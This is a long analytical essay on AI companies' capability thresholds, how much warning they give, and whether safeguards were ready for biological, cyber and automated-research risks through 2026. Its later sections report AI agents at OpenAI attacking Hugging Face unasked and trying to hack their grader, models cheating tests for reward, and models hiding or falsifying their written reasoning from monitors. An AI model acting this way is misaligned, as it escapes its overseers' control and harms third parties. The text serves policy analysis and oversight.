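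A single well-documented case can still refute a claim that something always or never happens. IBM's work on DES shows that institutions can act before a public demonstration. Enigma shows that an organisation can fail to protect itself even when it owns the problem and stands to gain from the solution.

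## How AI capability thresholds work and how much warning they give

Since 2023, AI companies have been writing rules for capabilities that their systems do not yet have. A company names a level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold, says how it will test for it, and promises safeguards if a model reaches it. As with Grace's fire alarm, people choose the threshold in advance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

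Testers can't ask a model to build a real weapon, so they set it tasks that stand in for parts of the job and give it the software tools a determined user would add. Senior staff then judge whether the results and other evidence show that the model has reached the threshold. A model may do worse on a test than it would when other people use it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

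### What the frameworks define

The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because the current one, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

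| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical education make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential; or replaces a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team making a new one | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
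| Cyberattacks | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of flaws. Critical: does so without people against many well-defended critical systems | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as giving each researcher a mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast for several months | Has already made AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past; or can fully automate the research |

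Anthropic defines the doubling most exactly. It means as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the old pace. Because gains multiply, a company whose computing power and methods together improve ninefold each year would need an improvement of

9 × 9 = 81

times in a year to count as having doubled its pace. The comparison is with the fastest progress the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.

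But an exact definition can still be hard to apply. Someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google DeepMind gives no numbers for "substantially" or "severe scale", so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached the level. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High biological threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. It adds that the cyber threshold requires automation, although a model could make human attackers far more dangerous before it automated anything.

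Anthropic's biological thresholds are easier to argue about because they are specific. For new weapons, the company describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, a model that would replace one of perhaps a few hundred experts, and harm at least comparable to COVID-19. Its lack of a cyber threshold is harder to defend, since both competitors have one. Anthropic can still restrict a model that is good at hacking, but this policy doesn't require it to.

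### When the trigger has to come

The company has to notice that the trigger has occurred, then build the safeguard. Let *A* be how far the trigger comes ahead of the dangerous capability, *d* the delay in detecting the trigger, and *P* the preparation time. The safeguard is ready in time if

*A* ≥ *d* + *P*.

Suppose a company tests its models every four months and needs nine months to build a safeguard. An ability that appears the day after a test goes unnoticed for almost four months, so the trigger must come up to thirteen months before the danger. The company could choose from three kinds of trigger:

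| Trigger | How far ahead it comes | When the safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast, acted on at once | 18 months | 9 months early |
| A weaker ability that tends to come first | 12 months | Between 3 months early and 1 month late |
| The dangerous capability itself | 0 months | 9 to 13 months late |

If the company starts work when it detects the weaker ability, it finishes in time as long as it detects that ability within three months of its appearance. With tests every four months, this would happen about three times in four if the ability were equally likely to appear at any point between tests. Monthly tests would guarantee that the company finishes in time. They would help little if it waited for the capability itself, because it would still finish at least nine months late. When tests are four months apart, a test that misses an ability already present adds another four months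 to the delay.

The forecast leaves the most time, but it can be wrong. If the capability came 30 percent early, the largest error Fye and colleagues allowed, the safeguard would still be ready with over three months to spare. If the capability came after six months, the safeguard would be three months late, and if it never came, the company would have paid for a safeguard it didn't need.

A company can also make up for a late trigger by holding the model back until the safeguard works. OpenAI promises to do this for models that reach its High level. Biologists did the same in 1974, when they paused their experiments until there were rules. Holding a model back prevents customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal it, it could do damage inside the company, and a competitor could release one just as capable. Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment only before a new model's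 first outside release, though it may test earlier. Its staff could therefore use a model for some time before anyone fully assesses it.

Google DeepMind does set "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. The alert covers the time between assessments, but it may not leave enough time to prepare. In the example, a company could reach the capability less than four months after its alert, with most of its nine months of preparation still to do. Google DeepMind says that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, but that it may choose the specific ones only when the model reaches it, which would lengthen the preparation. OpenAI had the same problem in 2025, when it had not yet specified safeguards for its Critical level, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

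Anthropic's original policy built in more warning. Its tests were supposed to leave a margin, so that a model judged safe would stay below the threshold until its effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods, had grown sixfold. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's own illustration, that takes

log 6 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.82 years,

or about ten months. If AI progress doubled in speed, the same margin would last only five. The threshold for automated research therefore matters for the others too, because faster research shortens the warning that every test gives.

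Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024. It explained that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be, and that its tests in one area had never been designed to measure it. This explanation is reasonable, since a false number gives no protection. But uncertainty about how close a danger is usually calls for a larger margin, and Anthropic instead replaced the requirement with informal estimates.

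### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow on its own. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will determine the pace of AI development.

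In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will then wait only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. A company that needs nine months for a safeguard and has a three-month lead would therefore go ahead six months before the safeguard was ready. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, and it will then wait until its own match theirs. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

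OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Google DeepMind may accept weaker safeguards when other public models are just as capable but poorly protected, because its own model would then add little risk. Each company's reasoning makes sense by itself, but together the clauses mean that one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them, much as the Paris physicists' refusal ended Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939.

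Other revisions have moved in both directions:

- Anthropic lengthened the longest interval between full tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late and deciding that teams were rushing. It also gave up a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one.
- The October 2024 update that lengthened the interval also added a threshold for automated research. In 2026 Anthropic began to require public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review of some of them.
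- OpenAI stopped tracking mass persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, a decision that Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found unconvincing. Google DeepMind has since added a tentative threshold for harmful manipulation.
- In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for less severe harm. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version better overall, but still too reliant on the company's own judgment.

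The companies have become more open about their reasoning while committing less firmly to a particular response. This openness helps outsiders notice when a threshold is triggered late, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to prepare.

### The dispute over acting on forecasts

Those who want to act on forecasts argue that proof comes too late to be useful. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this case against OpenAI's Critical research threshold. At five times the normal pace, 35 months' worth of progress could accumulate in seven months, before OpenAI had confirmed that the pace had lasted "several months". (OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research agent, could be met sooner.) Instead of waiting for that demonstration, the paper proposes stopping at a weaker ability that comes first, when a model can succeed half the time on tasks that take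 a person two months. An independent body would do the measuring.

Anthropic's policy goes further by counting a doubling of progress that the company either observes or expects. In November 2026, the company decided that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. The wording matters because, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them has already happened. Anthropic had told investors that, at least once, it had noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

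But outsiders find it hard to check a forecast. According to Zinner, METR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence, said the company's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things. Anthropic's forecast led it to a more cautious conclusion, but another company could use an equally private forecast to conclude that it had plenty of time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known critics of restricting AI based on predictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and institutions adopt even powerful tools slowly, so AI will change society over decades, leaving time to respond to problems as they appear. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in few hands, arguing that if policymakers guard against the wrong danger, society gives up real benefits, concentrates power in a few companies,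 and leaves defenders with fewer tools. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm, often by strengthening defences outside the model, such as filters for fraudulent email.

The history of prediction partly supports scientists who don't prepare for a capability they foresee. Forecasters have often got dates wrong, and the governments that ignored Bill Joy's call to give up nanotechnology lost nothing by it. Safeguards also use resources even when they work. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing needed by about 20 percent.

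Slow adoption gives less protection against misuse, however. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a new tool, but a criminal can use the tool to attack the hospital without waiting for any institution to change. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that attackers face other obstacles, such as the need for practical laboratory skill, and that defenders can raise those obstacles, but this also takes time. A country that wants better disease surveillance or more secure hospital software in place when a dangerous model appears has to start work beforehand, so resilience also depends on acting on a forecast.

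The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what a forecast should justify. Companies can start cheap, reversible preparations on a forecast and wait for stronger evidence before restricting anyone. Suppose design takes seven of the nine months in the example and installation takes two. If the company does the design when it sees the forecast, it can wait until the weaker ability appears before installing anything. The weaker ability then has to appear only six months before the dangerous one instead of thirteen, which allows four months for detection and two for installation. If the forecast is wrong, the company has spent money on a design it doesn't need. The compromise fails if the two abilities arrive almost together, and nobody can rule that out in advance.

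OpenAI has a rule for uncertain test results as well as uncertain dates. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level. This lets staff act sooner, since they don't have to wait until they are sure, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

### What experts want from thresholds

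*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how thresholds should work. The researchers came from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

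| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The companies' frameworks do badly by these standards because each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own models and can change its framework's text. Most participants agreed that companies should disclose when a model exceeds a threshold, but not on what else should follow. One of the most divisive questions was whether pauses in development should depend on capability thresholds. Participants from companies were less keen on telling an independent public body that a model had exceeded a capability threshold, averaging 0.50 compared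 with 1.33 for everyone else.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Some participants questioned thresholds anyway, because nobody can reliably estimate the risks. The survey is better evidence of what experts dislike, above all companies assessing their own work, than of support for any particular trigger.

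### What laws and the White House accord require

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess capability thresholds, and then follow it. They can revise the framework if they publish the changes and their reasons. The state therefore enforces commitments that the companies write themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI each handle their duties under the law in a document separate from their better-known voluntary policies, and OpenAI (2026) says its document also covers European rules. A company that weakens its voluntary policy therefore doesn't necessarily break the law.

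New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own threshold. None of the three states requires official approval before a company releases a model.

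The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives no agency the power to stop a release. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

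The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which has them define tiers of risk and estimate when a model will reach the next tier. This makes forecasting routine, though companies still do it themselves. Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but if the Commission finds a serious risk, it can demand that they restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine them if they refuse.

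## Whether safeguards were ready as AI systems reached the thresholds

A company that plans its safeguards around a forecast needs the forecast to be roughly right. AI abilities have often arrived years earlier than forecasters expected, and sometimes decades later.

### Errors in both directions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

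An event with an 8.6 percent chance happens about one time in twelve, so a single miss proves little. But forecasters also did badly on questions that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed in 2021. They expected the best score on a test of competition mathematics to reach about 13 percent by June 2022, and it reached 50 percent. Progress fell short of their forecasts only on a defensive skill, recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the system.

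Older predictions often erred in the other direction, expecting change too soon. The economist Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion in a match. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, advised people to stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after that. Reading scans is only part of the job, and hospitals adopt new tools slowly.

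Even people who expected very fast progress have recently underestimated it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that actual progress is several months ahead of that scenario. That error is small compared with Simon's thirty years, but it is enough to make a safeguard late if it takes nine months to build.

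### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that within two or three years AI might supply the steps most people are missing to carry out a large biological attack. That September, Anthropic's first policy on AI risks described stronger safeguards for a model able to give such help. By early 2025 the company had tested the main safeguard, a set of filters that check both requests and answers to block help with biological weapons.

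Anthropic switched on the safeguards with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, twenty-two months after the Senate testimony. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that this one had reached the threshold, and that settling the question would take more study. The company also added more than a hundred security controls to make the model harder to steal.

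On 17 July, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs, as High risk for biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an alert threshold for such help. Outside groups ran some of the tests on these models, but each company judged the results for itself.

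Anthropic and OpenAI were ready for the first biological threshold, at least by their own standards, because they had built the safeguards in advance and used them without waiting for proof of danger. It is much harder to say whether the safeguards prevented anything. Nobody is known to have made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, but that may be because the laboratory work is still too difficult for most people.

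Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it against the company's second biological threshold, which concerns new weapons and expert teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the company's description of its tests. Participants had 16 hours for a research task. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reproducing work done with the smaller Claude Opus 5.5.

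But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. Anthropic decided that it had not reached the second threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed. But he objected that the company hadn't said what score would have changed its decision, and he doubted that this kind of test would reveal a sudden improvement in advance. The mixed results make his first objection more important. The model saves experts a great deal of time, which is worrying, but its plans are still poor, and nobody outside the company knows how Anthropic weighs the two.

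The filters also cover only models whose developers install them. Several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and an American company's filters do not apply to those. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap holds, governments have about a year at most after an American model becomes dangerous to improve disease surveillance and other defences outside the model.

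### Cyberattacks

The first serious misuse came before the companies had applied any cyber threshold. OpenAI had included cyberattacks in its framework in December 2023. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI first treated a model as High risk for cyberattacks in February 2026. Anthropic still has no cyber threshold.

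In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them by then. The company kept the model from general release and gave selected companies and software maintainers access first so that they could repair their programs. By July, a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by AI company employees, could cite two benchmarks showing that AI agents find and exploit flaws in real software.

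Patching is slow because people have to confirm each flaw and write and test a repair, which users then have to install. If a model finds 1,000 flaws in its first month and maintainers can repair 200 a month, they need five months to catch up, even if the model finds nothing more. Restricting access to the model protects software only until someone else has one as good, and Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The restriction was sensible, but defenders needed a faster way to repair software before such a model existed.

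Anthropic has since released its strongest models in two forms, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos is less restricted, and organisations doing defensive or medical work can apply to use it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that government directives had forced the company to pull earlier versions. So a government has stopped a release in practice, although no American law requires companies to get approval first.

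Restricting who may use a model doesn't control what the model does inside the company developing it. In 2026, a group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Unreleased models were responsible, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

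The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor, so his account calls for some caution, but he also writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. OpenAI tightened its controls on internal use only after the harm had occurred.

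### Automated AI research

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The statement said that tools for deliberately slowing this work did not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In August, the company's public risk report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

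A difference of 0.03 is far too small to measure, so the public statement gave a misleading impression of safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which the company meant as an early warning.

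METR also measured the speed-up itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| METR's estimate | Times the earlier pace |
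|---|---|
| Overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, across other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

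Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She also estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

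½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight. If computing power is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

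The match between ten and twelve is weak support for either number. People judge their own speed poorly. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people have not necessarily become better at judging how much they help. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and it depends on assuming that labour and computing power are equally important.

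Anthropic was slower than its critics to declare the threshold met. Early in November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz objected when the system card for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, did not count the threshold as met. By the end of the month, Anthropic had decided that it was. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic took about four months to recognize it.

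| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | July 2023, Amodei's testimony | December 2023, OpenAI's framework | October 2024, Anthropic's threshold |
| Demonstration or first harmful use | None known; Anthropic could not rule out the ability in May 2025 | September 2025, attacks on about thirty organisations | Progress about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 |
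| Safeguard | May 2025, filters and security | February 2026 at OpenAI; restricted access at Anthropic in April | November 2026, a short waiting period |
| Who judged | The companies | The companies | Anthropic, with METR reviewing |
| Result | Ready for the first threshold | Late | Not ready |

### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced several new precautions, including a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had postponed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier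 model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

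Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median results from the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long they would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

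| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
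| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3½ to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay gains only an estimated two to three days because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The waiting periods achieve more because they apply to every new model, though researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are very uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right because both groups relied on the same model of AI progress.

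The estimate of two to three days also leaves out part of the delay's purpose. Engineers get six more weeks to secure a new model before there is anything to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time as before. That may help secure this one model, but it is very little time for the much larger problem of keeping control of AI that does its own research. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

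Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the promised change to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would use the computers for another stage of their training. Another answered that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which would be expensive.

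*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest investors expected the pause to be very expensive.

The deeper disagreement is about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research first, to show that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei also wants international coordination, but as one step among several. If Lifland is right about how long the work would take, no company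 could delay long enough on its own.

### Evaluators and employees inside the companies

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', comparing them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The evaluators were at work by November, and by then the White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry. They can check claims that people without such access cannot, such as whether a pretraining delay is real. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models.

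Without METR's access, the public would not have learned that Anthropic's private report was less reassuring than the public one. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold details that could help competitors speed up their research. That is a legitimate concern, and the company let METR publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Google's quantum researchers faced a similar choice over their attack on elliptic curves, but they could publish a proof that others could check, and nobody has an equivalent for evidence about the speed of research.

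More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for an Axios report published on 24 November. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

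Researchers described two technical problems to Mills. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Developers also check models by reading the reasoning they write before answering, but the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version. This safeguard therefore becomes less reliable as models improve.

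OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. The two dozen sources were anonymous and may not represent companies with thousands of employees. But neither company denied having such models, and Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

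### Where AI resembles the earlier cases, and where it differs

Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want AI companies to slow down together, because each company fears losing ground to competitors if it slows down alone. In 1939, Joliot-Curie's physics group in Paris refused to withhold its results partly because of the same fear. AI companies also judge work in which they have a large stake, as NIH did when it funded the bird flu experiments and ran the board that reviewed them.

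The employees have behaved differently from the roughly sixty outsiders who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. More than a thousand employees signed a public statement, and others went to a reporter. Speaking up is easier when many colleagues do it at the same time, and the employees were not accusing any one person of misconduct.

AI is also different because the people making the predictions are building the system. Amodei can postpone a training run, whereas Shor could not order a bank to replace its encryption. IBM's designers had the same advantage with DES and used it well, but they could strengthen their cipher without giving up a product. An AI company has to hold back the thing it sells. Its warnings that AI will soon be extremely powerful may also attract investors as well as regulators.

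Developers also cannot start some preparation until they have built a capable enough model. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. This is persuasive for research on deception, which needs a model capable of deceiving, but not for protecting models from theft, which companies could have done years ago with ordinary security methods.

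Companies measure AI progress far more often than anyone measured progress towards the earlier capabilities. Szilard waited five years for an experiment that supported his idea, while AI companies test new models every few months. Frequent measurements have given these companies earlier warning, but have not settled when they should act. METR's 95 percent range for Anthropic's speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so the company could have defended saying either that its pace had doubled or that it had not.

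Another difference is that one AI system has many capabilities. NIH could refuse to fund one flu experiment and keep paying for the rest. A model that helps engineers find flaws in their software can also help an attacker find them, so withholding the model prevents both uses. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Keeping such models private therefore sacrifices much more than the 1974 pause did, because biologists could continue most of their other experiments. Anthropic made two versions of its strongest model to try to avoid this choice, but this approach depends on the filters working.

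AI can also shorten the time available to prepare for it. Physicists had to discover each step towards the bomb themselves, but AI now does part of the research that produces more capable AI. If Anthropic crossed its threshold in mid-July and recognised this only in November, its models advanced about as much in those four months as they once would have in eight.
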